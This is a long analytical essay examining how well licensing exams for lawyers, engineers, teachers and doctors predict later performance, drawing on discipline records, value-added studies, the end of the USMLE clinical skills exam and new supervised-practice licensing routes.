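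Raters also tended to give a lawyer similar marks on all 26 skills. Scott and colleagues take this to mean that the skills reflect one underlying quality, effectiveness as a lawyer. But raters could equally have formed a general impression of each lawyer and applied it to every skill. If so, the ratings partly measure how well a lawyer impresses people, which matters in legal practice but is not the same as serving clients well. Supervisors' ratings of American doctors, for example, did not predict how the doctors' patients fared.

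The Nevada data are compatible with either a very weak or a moderate relationship between bar scores and what judges and supervisors value, so they do not show that bar scores are useless as predictors. More ratings of each lawyer, from people the lawyer did not choose, would narrow the range considerably.

### Bar scores and discipline

Discipline records cover far more lawyers than surveys can. In *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, Anderson and Muller (2019) collected the public records of 240,707 lawyers who joined the California bar between 1975 and 2016. About 2.7 percent had been disciplined or had resigned while facing charges. Almost none were disciplined in their first ten years of practice, but the share with a discipline record then rose steadily to about 5 percent after 35 years.

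California does not publish individual bar scores, so Anderson and Muller estimated them. They took the typical admission-test score at each lawyer's law school, used national data to convert it into an expected bar score, and assigned that score to every graduate of the school. Their estimates were close to the actual averages from July 2016. For Stanford, they predicted 1605, and the actual average was 1620.

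They then fitted a model to 104,992 lawyers:

log odds of discipline = 15.98 − 0.138s − 0.186t + 0.0016st

Here s is the estimated bar score divided by ten, and t is the number of years since admission. In the model, the chance of discipline over 35 years is 8.8 percent for a score of 1440, California's pass mark at the time. It is 19 percent for 1330, which some law school deans had proposed as a new pass mark, and 3.7 percent for 1552.5, the average for people who passed on their first attempt.

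The 19 percent figure is much less reliable than it appears. California's pass mark had been 1440 or its equivalent throughout the period, so nobody in the data had become a lawyer with a score of 1330. That part of the curve is based on lawyers from schools where a typical graduate might score about 1330, but all of them had eventually met the higher pass mark. Anderson and Muller acknowledge that such lawyers score above their school's average. They suspect that the true risk at 1330 is higher than 19 percent, but say a straight-line relationship would put it nearer 15 percent.

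School averages also reflect the kinds of jobs graduates take. Graduates of less selective schools more often work alone or in small firms, where most discipline occurs. A lawyer without office staff is more likely to miss a client's call, and lawyers who serve individuals get more complaints than lawyers who serve companies. If those jobs account for the difference in discipline between schools, two graduates of the same school with very different bar scores might face the same risk of discipline.

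Anderson and Muller had one indirect sign of whether individual lawyers had failed the exam, which was the month they joined the California bar. Most people who join in December passed at their first attempt, while more than half of those who join in June had failed before. After 35 years, 4.7 percent of the December group had been disciplined, compared with 9.1 percent of the June group. Because each group includes both first-time passers and repeaters, they estimate separate rates of about 3.8 percent for first-time passers and over 12 percent for repeaters. This comparison doesn't depend on school averages, but the difference could still come from the jobs that people take afterwards rather than from what the exam measures.

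They also report that disciplined lawyers who had to retake the California exam to get their licences back passed in only 37 of 360 attempts. However, Scott and colleagues describe an experiment by Foster (2021) in which 16 practising lawyers with the "super lawyers" distinction took a simulated multiple-choice bar exam. None would have passed, and those who had practised longest got the fewest answers right. The experiment was small and the lawyers had nothing at stake, but it suggests that people forget what they learned for the exam, so a disciplined lawyer's poor result decades later is weak evidence of how they scored when they were young.

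In *Is Bar Exam Failure a Harbinger of Professional Discipline?*, Kinsler (2017) used the actual exam histories of 7,256 Tennessee lawyers. Those who passed on their second attempt were about twice as likely to be disciplined as those who passed on their first. The risk rose with the number of attempts, as did the specific risk of discipline for incompetence or for lack of diligence, such as failing to communicate with clients. Kinsler argues that lack of diligence and incompetence are causes of both exam failure and discipline. Wakeford and colleagues offered a similar explanation for sanctions against British doctors.

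A third study, by Levin, Zozula and Siegelman in Connecticut, found that lawyers who had failed the bar exam were more likely to be disciplined, even after the researchers adjusted for facts from the lawyers' character checks. The effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included law school grades and the school's rank.

Markovic (2022), in *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?*, takes this result to mean that the exam has no demonstrated effect of its own. Anderson and Muller had explained it differently in their 2019 article, arguing that failing the exam loses its apparent effect because law school grades predict bar scores so well. In a New York study, grades and bar scores correlated at 0.68 after adjustment for law school selectivity. Muller, in Excess of Democracy's *A literature review of some studies about the bar exam*, adds that law schools can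 hardly call the exam meaningless without admitting the same of their own grades.

The Connecticut result suggests that bar scores may add little to what a regulator could learn from a law school transcript. It does not show that the scores fail to predict discipline, because when two measures overlap as much as bar scores and law school grades do, adjusting for one will remove most of the other's apparent effect.

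Discipline is also a poor measure of how well lawyers do their jobs. In 2019 only about a quarter of 1 percent of American lawyers were disciplined, and the quality of the others' work surely varied. Only 4 percent of the Connecticut cases concerned competence. Clients often cannot tell that their lawyer made a mistake, and authorities rarely punish prosecutors for misconduct. A link between bar scores and discipline may therefore reflect how reliably lawyers respond to clients more than how well they understand the law.

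### States with lower pass marks or no exam

*Examining the California Cut Score* (Winick, Quintanilla and colleagues, 2020) found no relationship between a jurisdiction's bar exam pass mark and complaints, formal charges or sanctions against its lawyers. It used discipline statistics from up to 48 jurisdictions between 2013 and 2018. The comparison matters because, if low scorers are riskier, jurisdictions with lower pass marks might be expected to have more discipline. A separate paper by three of the same researchers (its abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Does the bar exam protect the public or just punish would-be lawyers?*) reached the same conclusion, but it used data from the same years, so it is not independent confirmation.

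A high pass mark widens the gap in pass rates between white and Black candidates. Winick and colleagues calculated that at California's mark of 1440, 805 of every 1,000 white candidates eventually passed, but only 531 of every 1,000 Black candidates. A mark of 1300 would have roughly halved that gap. Winick is from Monterey College of Law, which had campaigned for a lower mark in California.

Comparisons between states are an imprecise test, however, because states run their disciplinary systems differently. From 2015 to 2017, Idaho charged 0.70 lawyers per 100 each year and Oklahoma 0.10, according to Markovic's figures. This gap probably reflects differences in enforcement as well as in lawyers' behaviour. Many lawyers practising in those years had also joined the profession long before, perhaps under a different pass mark.

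Comparing lawyers within one state avoids much of this. Wisconsin still lets graduates of its two law schools practise without taking a bar exam if they have completed certain courses, a rule called the diploma privilege. Lawyers from other schools have to take the exam. More than thirty states once had some form of the privilege, and their reasons for ending it weren't always about competence. Markovic recounts that South Carolina abolished its version in 1950, just before the first class graduated from a law school the state had created for Black students.

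Markovic reviewed 666 public disciplinary decisions in Wisconsin from 2005 to 2019. Lawyers with the diploma privilege made up 62.9 percent of the state's practising lawyers and accounted for 62.0 percent of the decisions. Leaving out lawyers who now work elsewhere raises their share of the decisions to 64.0 percent. Neither share differs from 62.9 percent by a statistically significant amount. Random samples of 50 lawyers with the privilege and 50 without it looked similar in experience, gender and type of practice.

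These data rule out a large difference but allow a modest one. Without the out-of-state lawyers, there were 347 decisions for 8,028 diploma lawyers (about 4.3 per 100) and 195 for 4,729 others (about 4.1 per 100). The ratio is 1.05, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.88 to 1.25, so the rate for diploma lawyers might be up to a quarter higher. Wisconsin also has a low pass mark, and most of its diploma lawyers would probably have passed the exam.

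Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, came closer to an experiment. Four states ended their diploma privilege in the 1980s, so he could compare lawyers licensed before and after the change. The two groups had similar rates of public sanctions for the first ten years of their careers. Small differences appeared after a decade, and larger but still modest ones after two. Markovic reports the overall estimate that 3.9 percent of lawyers were sanctioned within 25 years, compared with 5.1 percent if the new requirements had not been introduced.

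All four states also introduced a separate exam on professional ethics at about the same time as this change, and one tightened its character checks. In other work, Rozema estimated that the ethics exam reduces misconduct by about 20 percent. That would lower a rate of 5.1 percent to about 4.1 percent, leaving very little of the decline to attribute to the bar exam.

Markovic also doubts that an exam taken at the start of a career could begin to affect behaviour only twenty years later. But new lawyers are rarely disciplined for anything, which makes the delay less surprising. In California, the gap between first-time passers and repeaters also widened over their careers.

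### How scores can predict discipline when the requirement changes little

High scorers can perform better as lawyers even if requiring the exam changes little, so the studies of individual lawyers and the studies of exam requirements don't necessarily contradict each other. Archer and colleagues drew the same distinction for doctors. In the long run the bar exam keeps out few people. Nearly 90 percent of those who graduated from accredited law schools in 2017 passed a bar exam within two years.

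Suppose 1,000 law graduates want to practise and the exam permanently excludes 100 of them. Suppose also that 5 percent of the 900 who pass would be disciplined during their careers, and that 12 percent of the excluded group would be if they were allowed to practise, roughly the rate that Anderson and Muller estimate for repeaters. Without the exam, 45 + 12 = 57 of the 1,000 would be disciplined, or 5.7 percent. With it, the rate is 5.0 percent. The exam lowers the overall rate by only 0.7 percentage points, even though the excluded graduates are more than twice as likely to be disciplined as those who pass. A difference that small would be hard to detect by comparing states whose charge rates differ sevenfold.

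In the same example, the exam keeps out 12 people who would have been disciplined and 88 who would not. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 12 would have caused and what clients lose by having 88 fewer lawyers to choose from.

The 12 percent is a guess, since nobody can observe how people who never pass would have behaved as lawyers. Markovic points out that these people differ from those who fail once and pass later. Those who never pass are more likely to come from poorer backgrounds or minority groups, and some stop because they can't afford another attempt. Their risk might be no higher than anyone else's, or it might be much higher if the exam keeps out people who could not do the work at all.

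The example also leaves out any effect the exam has on preparation. If students learn more law because they have to take an exam, lawyers at every score level benefit, and comparing high and low scorers would not reveal that benefit. Rozema's comparison would capture it if the extra learning reduced discipline, but Markovic's might not. Wisconsin's diploma students still have to complete required courses, and some may prepare for another state's exam.

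California will eventually provide a better test of pass marks. Its Supreme Court lowered the mark from 1440 to 1390 in 2020, so some lawyers now practising there would have failed under the old mark. State officials have their individual scores, which Anderson and Muller lacked. But since California lawyers are rarely disciplined in their first ten years, the comparison will not show much until well into the 2030s.

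### Whether a bar exam is supposed to predict anything

Bar examiners respond to all of this research by saying that the exam was never meant to predict how lawyers perform. Susan Case, then NCBE's director of testing, made this argument in The Bar Examiner in November 2009. A college or law school admission test is meant to predict how students will do later, and researchers can check it against their grades. The bar exam, she wrote, establishes whether candidates can apply their knowledge and skills to the problems in front of them that day, and it "does not attempt to predict their performance in the future."

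Case gave four reasons why predicting lawyers' performance would be an unreasonable goal for the exam. Nobody has a fair, measurable standard of good lawyering that fits every kind of practice. Candidates who fail never practise, so there is no way to check whether they would have done badly. A disappointing result could be due to a wrong pass mark rather than a flaw in the exam. And lawyers who know the law may still fail their clients because they drink, lie or miss deadlines. She would instead judge the exam by whether its content matches what new lawyers need to know, its scores are reliable, and those scores relate sensibly to other measures such as law school grades.

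A test of minimum competence does not have to rank the people who pass it. If everyone above the pass mark knew enough to practise safely, differences in their scores might not matter, and a weak correlation between scores and performance among licensed lawyers would not be a flaw in the exam. The medical and legal studies that compare high and low scorers among people who passed do not directly test whether passing shows minimum competence.

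But a licence permits future work, so refusing one because of an exam result only makes sense if the result helps predict how well the person would do that work. Case herself writes that a lack of competence would harm practice and put clients at risk, and Kane justifies licensing exams in much the same way. Both arguments imply that people below the pass mark would serve clients worse, on average, than people above it. This is a prediction, although a more limited one than a forecast of someone's whole career.

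There are more ways to check how people who fail the bar exam would perform as lawyers than Case suggests. Some people fail at first and practise later, others fail in one state but would pass in another, and Wisconsin licenses people who never took the exam. These groups are imperfect stand-ins for candidates who never pass, but each provides some evidence about lawyers whom a stricter rule would have kept out. In Nevada, Scott and colleagues saw ratings decline gently with exam scores, with no sudden drop below the pass mark, though the people in their sample who had failed all passed later.

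The evidence Case prefers is necessary, but it mainly supports the earlier steps of Kane's chain. Reviewing the questions and checking reliability can show that the exam measures legal knowledge and applied skills consistently, and that it covers subjects new lawyers use. These checks can't show that candidates who lack that knowledge on exam day would harm clients, because lawyers can look up the law, ask a colleague or learn an unfamiliar subject before taking a case.

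## Engineering, where outcomes are hard to observe, and teaching, where they are recorded

Researchers can check medical and bar exams against practice using hospital deaths and disciplinary records, although these are imperfect measures. For engineering, a brief search found no studies linking FE or PE scores, or the licence itself, to structural failures, insurance claims or discipline, although some may exist. Teaching outcomes are much easier to observe because US states test many of their pupils every year. Researchers can therefore estimate how much a teacher's class learned and compare that with the teacher's own exam scores.

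### How engineers get a licence, and why most don't

To be licensed, an American engineer normally needs an accredited degree and about four years of experience, as well as passing scores on the FE and PE exams. According to *PE Certification*, a guide from the engineering association IEEE, the experience must be supervised work of increasing responsibility, and a licensed engineer has to verify it.

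Most engineers never get a licence. *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) reports that 31 percent of civil engineers had one in 2012, compared with 9 percent each of electrical and industrial engineers. State laws require a licence only for certain tasks. When states began to regulate engineering in the early twentieth century, employers largely opposed strict rules but would accept licensing if they could still use unlicensed people for most of the work. Machine Design's *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* argues that these exemptions are dangerous.

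Licensed engineers decide for themselves which jobs they are competent to take on, so they may take on work much harder than anything on the exam they passed. Structure magazine (2018), which covers structural engineering, argues that this reliance on self-evaluation badly weakens the licensing system.

### What is known about the engineering exams

The closest thing to empirical evidence on the PE exam is data on who passes it. Florida lets candidates take the exam before they have any engineering experience, but the Florida Board of Professional Engineers cites NCEES statistics showing that first-time candidates are more likely to pass if they have worked for a few years. This suggests that the exam measures something engineers learn on the job, though people who wait may also prepare better. The statistics don't show whether engineers who pass design safer structures.

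Hur and colleagues collected pass rates from state boards. California's annual rate averaged about 40 percent, while Idaho's was well above 80. They found that strict licensing rules had little effect on wages or hours, but they did not study safety.

Engineers have argued about safety mostly from anecdotes. Some want states to require a separate licence for designing major structures. NCEES already offers a 16-hour structural exam, created partly because the ordinary tests did not match complex structural work, according to Structure magazine (2017). Opponents reply that the lack of structural failures shows the current system is adequate, according to a Structure magazine article on their objections.

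Supporters point to a parking garage in Jacksonville, Florida, that collapsed during construction, killing one worker and injuring 20. Some of its columns were too weak to hold up the structure's own weight. The state board found that the structural engineer of record bore significant responsibility, and Structure magazine claims the collapse would have been much less likely if Florida had had structural licensing.

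Neither argument is strong evidence about the exams. Failures could be rare because the exams keep out bad engineers, because building codes require large safety margins, or because colleagues catch mistakes. One collapse can't show that a harder exam would help, because that requires comparing how often structures fail when their designers have and haven't passed it.

### Why engineering outcomes are hard to study

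Suppose one engineer in 10,000 is responsible for a serious failure each year, and engineers in the lower half of exam scores are twice as likely to be responsible as those in the upper half. Researchers who followed 10,000 engineers for ten years would expect about ten failures, with perhaps seven in the lower half. But if exam scores made no difference, seven or more of the ten would still fall in the lower half about 17 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 70 failures, or 70 years of data. By comparison, the Pennsylvania study of doctors included 4,021 deaths.

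It is also hard to decide who was responsible for a failure. A building is the work of several designers, a contractor and inspectors, all following codes that somebody else wrote. Blaming the wrong person is a bigger problem here than in the medical studies, because with only ten failures, two or three mistakes could change the result.

Mistakes may also stay hidden for decades. The Jacksonville columns failed at once because they couldn't support even the empty structure, but a building that is too weak to survive an earthquake will stand until one comes. By then the engineer may have retired, and the exam they took will have changed several times.

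Comparing licensed engineers with unlicensed ones would not solve these problems, because the law reserves certain work for licensed engineers. A civil engineer who designs bridges and an unlicensed engineer who designs washing machines face different risks, however good they are. Disciplinary action may be the most practical outcome to study. State boards investigate engineers, as the Florida case shows, so researchers with access to exam scores could attempt a study like the British one of sanctions against doctors.

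### How researchers measure teachers' results

Public school teachers in the US generally need a licence, which states usually call a certificate, so the tests they take to get it are licensing exams. In Texas, for instance, candidates take two multiple-choice exams, one on the subject they will teach and one on teaching and classroom management.

Researchers usually judge teachers by their value-added, the difference a teacher makes to pupils' test scores. They predict each pupil's score from earlier scores and background, then average how far the teacher's pupils score above or below their predictions. Economists' estimates suggest that a teacher one standard deviation better than average raises pupils' scores by about 0.1 standard deviations, or about five points on a test with a standard deviation of 50 points.

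A teacher's value-added estimate from a single year is noisy. Estimates for the same teacher in consecutive years correlate at roughly 0.5 in maths and 0.3 in reading. But teachers get a new class every year, so their estimates can be averaged. A five-year average has a reliability of about 0.83 in maths and 0.68 in reading, according to the Spearman–Brown formula.

The record is still incomplete. States mostly test reading and maths in certain grades, so music teachers and teachers of five-year-olds often have no value-added estimate. Pupils' test scores also capture only part of what good teachers do.

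### Do higher-scoring teachers get better results?

Teachers with higher exam scores tend to have somewhat higher value-added. A 2021 review by the National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ), a group that favours testing, covered 15 studies. According to the Virginia Department of Education's summary, eleven found a positive relationship between licensing scores and pupil outcomes, two had mixed results, one found a negative relationship and one found none.

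The department stresses that several of the positive results were not statistically significant and concludes that there is very little evidence of a significant relationship. That seems too pessimistic. If scores had no relationship to pupil outcomes, the chance that at least 11 of the 12 studies with a clear direction would be positive is about 0.3 percent. This calculation assumes the studies are independent, which they probably aren't, since researchers have used North Carolina's data repeatedly. Even so, the consistent direction suggests a real but weak relationship.

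Individual studies show how much the relationship depends on the test. *Teacher Licensure Tests* (2020), by Cowan, Goldhaber and colleagues, found that Massachusetts candidates' scores predicted both their value-added and their performance ratings when they later worked as teachers. *Teacher Effectiveness* (2013), by Shuls and Trivitt, found that licensing exams in Arkansas also had some predictive power, and that teachers who qualified by traditional and alternative routes differed little in quality.

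*What's in a Teacher Test?* (Goldhaber, Gratz and Theobald, 2016) confirmed that teachers' basic-skills scores modestly predicted maths gains in Washington State elementary schools. The study also examined subject tests for secondary teachers and, according to NCTQ's *But, We Still Need Licensure Tests* (2016), found that the biology test predicted pupils' results much better than the maths test did.

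A more realistic exam did not clearly do better. Washington also used to require the edTPA, which assessed candidates on their own classroom teaching. *Evaluating Prospective Teachers* (Goldhaber, Cowan and Theobald, 2017) found that passing it predicted effectiveness in reading but not in maths, although the score itself predicted maths results in some versions of the analysis. Once the result counted towards a licence, Hispanic candidates were more than three times as likely to fail as non-Hispanic white candidates.

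The same score can also correspond to different levels of teaching effectiveness in different groups. According to NCTQ, a 2010 study by Goldhaber and Hansen found that North Carolina's test underestimated how effective Black teachers would be. But NCTQ says the Massachusetts tests predict effectiveness regardless of a teacher's race.

### Do pass marks keep out weak teachers?

A score can rank teachers slightly better than chance and still be a poor basis for excluding them. Suppose exam scores and value-added correlate at 0.1, and a state permanently excludes the lowest-scoring 10 percent of candidates. The excluded candidates would have been, on average, about 0.18 standard deviations below the mean as teachers, but 43 percent of them would have been better than average. Excluding them would raise the average quality of the remaining teachers by about 0.02 standard deviations, and their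 pupils' scores by only about 0.002.

Goldhaber (2007), in *Everyone's Doing It, But What Does Teacher Testing Tell Us*, found a similar problem in North Carolina. He estimated that a stricter standard would remove some very ineffective teachers but also exclude effective teachers who made up 7 percent of the workforce.

A test may also discourage good candidates from applying. Angrist and Guryan (2003) explain this in *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* with a simple model. In it, a person's ability determines what they could earn in another job, and they become a teacher only if the salary, minus the cost of being tested, is higher than that.

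Suppose teaching pays $50,000, and what potential applicants could earn in other jobs is spread evenly from $20,000 upwards. Without a test, the people who apply could earn between $20,000 and $50,000 elsewhere, or $35,000 on average. Now suppose the state introduces a test that fails everyone who could earn less than $25,000 elsewhere and passes everyone else, but preparing for it is as unwelcome as a $5,000 pay cut. The test removes the weakest candidates but also deters the strongest, so the new teachers could earn between $25,000 and $45,000 elsewhere, which is still $35,000 on average.

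Angrist and Guryan then studied the spread of teacher testing, using national surveys that covered nearly 5,000 school districts in each round between 1987 and 2000. Over the first six years, the share of districts under a state basic-skills requirement rose from just over 40 percent to 70 percent. Testing raised teachers' wages by 3 to 5 percent with no observable effect on quality, according to NBER's *Teacher Certification Raises Salaries but not Quality* (2003). But Angrist and Guryan measured quality by indicators such as the average admission-test score at the teacher's college, not by what pupils learned.

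*Disparate Impacts of Teacher Certification Exams* (Deneault, Riehl and Zou, 2026) examines pupils' outcomes directly. In 2010 Texas replaced its exam for teachers of children up to grade 4 with one that also covered grades 5 and 6. The first-attempt pass rate fell from 94 to 77 percent among white candidates, and from 68 to 45 percent among Black and Hispanic candidates. Teachers who passed the harder exam had similar value-added to those who passed the easier one, although they should have had higher value-added if the harder exam had screened out weak teachers.

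They also compared what happened before and after the reform when schools had to replace experienced teachers who left. The harder exam reduced the share of new hires who were Black or Hispanic by 1.9 percentage points, but any effect on pupils' maths and English scores was small and not statistically significant.

The exam may still have measured something useful, because a mildly informative exam might change average pupil scores too little to detect. The reform also added material for older grades, which someone teaching six-year-olds may not need. But narrowly failing a first attempt cost white candidates an average of $7,800 in earnings over ten years, and Black and Hispanic candidates $12,200, largely because it delayed their entry into teaching.

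Some candidates give up after failing, and these may be the better ones. *Licensure Tests and Teacher Supply* (Orellana and Winters, 2025) compares people in Connecticut who scored just above or just below the pass mark on their first attempt, two groups that should have about the same teaching ability. Among those who became teachers, the ones who had narrowly failed had value-added about 0.02 standard deviations lower than the ones who had narrowly passed, though the difference was statistically significant only in English. This suggests that the better candidates were more likely to quit after failing, perhaps because they had other options.

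Orellana and Winters call this evidence suggestive. It applies only to candidates near the pass mark, so people who fail badly might still make much worse teachers. The effect on the supply of teachers is clearer. Failing the first attempt at a science or maths test made candidates 16 percent less likely to get a licence in those subjects, but failing the elementary test had no significant effect on whether they became teachers.

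Tests that candidates must pass before they start training can also shrink the supply of teachers. From 2013, a new basic-skills test led some states to raise their standards sharply, while others changed little. Law, Marks and Stern compared these states and summarise the results in the Archbridge Institute's *Teacher Shortages*. Raising the test's difficulty by one standard deviation reduced the number of teacher-training graduates by 22 percent, with little evidence that pupils did any better.

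### What exam makers can learn from outcomes

Exam makers can check their judgments against recorded results. The measurement specialist William Mehrens argues in *Assessing the Quality of Teacher Assessment Tests* for judging a licensing test mainly by its content, much as Case would judge the bar exam. But experts reviewing the content of Washington's tests could reasonably have approved both the biology and the maths papers. Only pupils' results showed that one predicted much better than the other.

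Researchers can use the same data to improve an exam. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Assessing Potential Outcomes-Based Licensure Test Standards* describes a project to find which parts of the Massachusetts tests best predict teachers' effectiveness, and whether giving those parts more weight would improve the prediction. NCBE's committees had to settle similar questions about the bar exam using their own judgment and practitioners' ratings.

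The PE exam might predict good engineering better than any teaching exam predicts good teaching, but nobody outside the profession can tell, because no one has published a comparison of its scores with outcomes. Researchers could make that comparison in teaching, so the weak results there don't show that teaching exams are worse. How well anyone can validate an exam depends as much on whether the work leaves a measurable record as on the exam itself.

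Local authorities in the United States often review engineers' drawings before they allow construction, and they find mistakes far more often than structures collapse. If they recorded serious mistakes by engineer and type of project, researchers would have an outcome common enough to compare with exam scores.

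## What training, supervision and discipline add to the exam

No American doctor, lawyer or engineer gets a licence just by passing an exam. Oregon State Bar's *Exam Results* (2026), for instance, tells successful candidates that passing is only one requirement for practising law. Some of what people infer from a pass is therefore due to the other requirements.

### From degree to discipline

The details vary by state, but the usual sequence looks like this.

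| Stage | Doctor | Lawyer | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Medical degree, including work with patients | Law degree | Accredited engineering degree |
| Exam | USMLE Steps 1 and 2, then Step 3 during or after residency | Bar exam, plus an ethics exam in most states | FE near graduation, PE usually after four years of work |
| Supervised work | Residency | None in most states | About four years |
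| Character review | Checks on criminal record and past discipline | Character and fitness review | References and disclosure of convictions |
| Renewal | Continuing education in most states | Continuing education in most states | Continuing education in most states |
| Discipline | State medical board | State bar or supreme court | State engineering board |

Teachers judge a student on many pieces of work over several years, so one lucky or unlucky day matters less than in an exam. In medical school they can also watch the student examine patients. But schools differ in strictness and have an interest in graduating their own students, which is one reason to have an exam they don't control.

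Supervisors can see whether a new doctor follows up a test result or a new engineer checks a colleague's figures. Supervisors' ratings of American medical residents did not predict how those doctors' patients later fared. But even supervisors who judge ability poorly can protect the public by correcting a mistake before it hurts anyone.

Character reviews look for dishonesty, which a candidate can easily hide in a written exam. Oregon publishes the names of bar applicants at least 45 days before admission, and the Oregon State Bar asks lawyers to report anything that bears on an applicant's moral character.

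Renewal requirements are meant to keep practitioners' knowledge from fading or going out of date. They are often a weak check, because many continuing education courses require attendance but no test. Discipline is based on what a practitioner has done, though it usually begins only after someone complains. The threat of discipline may also make practitioners more careful.

### What people assume about a candidate who passes

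People who treat a pass as evidence of competence usually assume that the candidate has worked on real cases. The USMLE does not require candidates to feel for a swollen liver, because its makers can expect medical schools and residency programmes to have taught that. The assumption is less safe in law, where a graduate may have had little contact with clients.

A pass mark for beginners, such as the NextGen bar exam's, is set on the assumption that they will keep learning and get guidance with complex work. To get that guidance, they have to notice when they need it. An exam can include a question about which patients should see a specialist, but the question prompts the candidate to consider the possibility. American licensing exams also don't deduct marks for wrong multiple-choice answers, so a candidate who has no idea should guess, while a doctor in the same position should stop and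 ask somebody.

Finally, people assume that a practitioner has something to lose. A doctor who harms a patient through carelessness can be sued or lose their career, so doctors have a reason to check a dose twice. The exam doesn't measure how a candidate responds to that pressure.

Suppose that, among people with the same training, the ability to examine a patient is unrelated to exam scores. If 95 percent of people who finish residency can examine a patient competently, then 95 percent of those who pass the exam can too. If only 5 percent of people who have just read textbooks can do it, the figure among those who pass is still 5 percent. The same score therefore supports different conclusions about candidates with different training, and a language model's training differs from residency even more than reading textbooks does.

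### The end of the clinical skills exam

Until 2020, American medical students also had to pass USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills, in which they saw several actors playing patients in a simulated clinic. The exam had only six test sites, and students paid for their own travel, according to Med School Watercooler (2021), a medical school's blog. The USMLE programme suspended the exam in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and planned to bring back a better version within 12 to 18 months. In January 2021, it announced that it had abandoned the plan (USMLE, 2021).

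In a podcast from USMLE (2021), two officials involved in the decision, David Johnson and Chris Feddock, said that no single factor had led to it. Candidates had complained about the fees and travel, and a remote exam raised problems with internet connections, supervision and equal access. The officials also doubted that they could build a much better exam in the time available. Neither cited evidence that the old exam had failed to measure clinical skills.

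Many students were glad when the Step 2 Clinical Skills exam ended. Mitchell (2021), in *Sponsors End USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam*, quotes one who felt that medical schools already tested students adequately. If that is right, students had to pay for an exam that repeated a check their schools had already done.

The argument for keeping the clinical skills exam is that it is independent of medical schools. A school that assesses its own students may be reluctant to fail them, and some schools may teach clinical skills less carefully when no outside examiner will test them. In its own announcement, USMLE described independent tests of clinical skills as important for licensing decisions and conceded that the simulated cases in Step 3 and the communication questions in Step 1 do not replace the exam.

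Doctors who trained abroad had also used the exam to qualify for American residencies. They need a certificate from the Educational Commission for Foreign Medical Graduates (ECFMG), which created several "Pathways" for them to show their clinical and communication skills in other ways.

*Validating ECFMG Certification Policy Changes Using ACGME Milestones* compared supervisors' six-month ratings of residents certified under the old and new rules. It covered 13,621 internationally trained doctors who started internal medicine residencies between 2021 and 2023. Ratings for patient care and communication did not differ significantly between the groups. Residents who had ever failed the old exam scored 0.10 points lower on patient care and 0.08 lower on communication. Both gaps are small compared with the half a point or so that family medicine residents typically gain from one rating to the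 next.

So the old exam measured something that supervisors later noticed, but replacing it made no detectable difference to the ratings. This is reassuring about the new rules, but it does not show that a clinical skills check is unnecessary, because ECFMG replaced one check with another. The study also provides no evidence about graduates of American schools, who lost the exam without getting a new national test.

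The way the study measured performance could also hide a general decline. It compared each resident with the average in the same programme, which allows for some programmes being stricter than others. Suppose all of a programme's new residents one year took the old exam and averaged 2.0, and all of the next year's came in under the new rules and averaged 1.8. If the programme's average is calculated separately for each year, both groups come out as average. The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because it disrupted doctors' training at about the same time as the rules changed.

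### Supervised practice in place of the bar exam

Most states don't require new lawyers to do supervised work, but several are trying it as a replacement for some or all of the bar exam. Oregon opened its Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination to law graduates in May 2024. Candidates work for at least 675 hours under an experienced lawyer with no record of public discipline, unless the state grants a waiver. They submit eight pieces of written work, along with evidence from two client meetings and two negotiations. State bar examiners grade the written work with confidential details removed. They don't watch the meetings or negotiations, so they rely on the supervisor's assessment of those.

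The supervisor has a strong reason to be careful. Pampena (2026), in *New Pathways to Practice*, describes Bayley Rea, who failed the bar exam after studying in the intensive care unit where her father was a patient. She then qualified through the programme in about seven months at a small-town firm. Her supervisor, Molly Tucker, reviewed everything she produced because "it's still my name and bar license going on it." Tucker compared the extra work to having one and a half times her normal caseload.

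By early January 2026, 205 people had applied and the state had accepted 194, according to ABA Journal's *As new licensure pathways crop up, how are they doing?*. By early 2026, 49 had full licences. Examiners had graded 1,333 pieces of work by October 2025, passing 81 percent, failing 12 percent and rejecting 7 percent as unsuitable for assessment.

Those failures show that the examiners reject some work, but candidates can keep submitting new pieces until enough pass. Someone whose writing meets the standard only half the time would need about 16 pieces to get eight passes. Grading sessions are about three months apart, according to Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Handbook for Provisional Licensees* (2026), so weak candidates lose time, but persistence helps them just as it helps people who retake the bar exam.

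In terms of Kane's chain, Oregon's programme is strong on extrapolation, because the work is real, but weaker on generalization. Twelve pieces of work are a small sample. If scores on any two pieces correlated at 0.2, as results on medical cases often do, the combined reliability of all twelve would be 0.75, below the conventional target of 0.8. Most participants also work in small firms on criminal or family cases, yet the licence covers every kind of law. To limit this problem, Oregon requires courses in eight core subjects.

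Other states combine exams and supervised work differently.

| State | Exam | Supervised work | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | None | 500 hours of public service during law school | First nine students completed their portfolios |
| Arizona | Bar exam, failed by no more than 10 points | Two years | 14 people had finished their first year by March |
| Utah | Written performance exam | 240 hours | Accepting its first applicants |
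| Nevada | 100 multiple-choice questions and three performance tests | 60 hours | 76 percent passed the first multiple-choice exam |
| New Mexico | None | 675 hours | Applications expected by summer 2027 |

Nevada's plan is the only one in the table that applies to every candidate. Law students can take the multiple-choice exam once they have completed 42 credits, and the first performance tests are due in January 2027, according to ABA Journal's *Large majority of test-takers pass first step of new three-pronged Nevada bar*. Candidates must pass each part separately, which the NextGen bar exam doesn't require.

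New Mexico's Supreme Court approved its route in July 2026. The court also hopes to bring lawyers to rural areas, where older lawyers can't find anyone to take over their clients (Law360 Pulse, *New Mexico Joins States With Alternative Atty License Paths*). Canada has gone further, with British Columbia's law schools switching from a bar exam to a four-phase skills course in autumn 2026. Several other provinces had already made the change, and Ontario is considering a similar one (Loriggio, 2026, *First batch of B.C. law students takes course over bar exam*).

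The largest dataset on supervised candidates comes from California, which gave provisional licences to some law graduates during the pandemic and to others who had narrowly failed the bar exam. In a 2022 survey described in The Practice's *Practice-Ready Licensing* (2024), 86 percent of the candidates reported communicating with clients and 77 percent advising them. More than two thirds of supervisors had no problem at all with candidates' mistakes, and 4.4 percent were greatly concerned about them.

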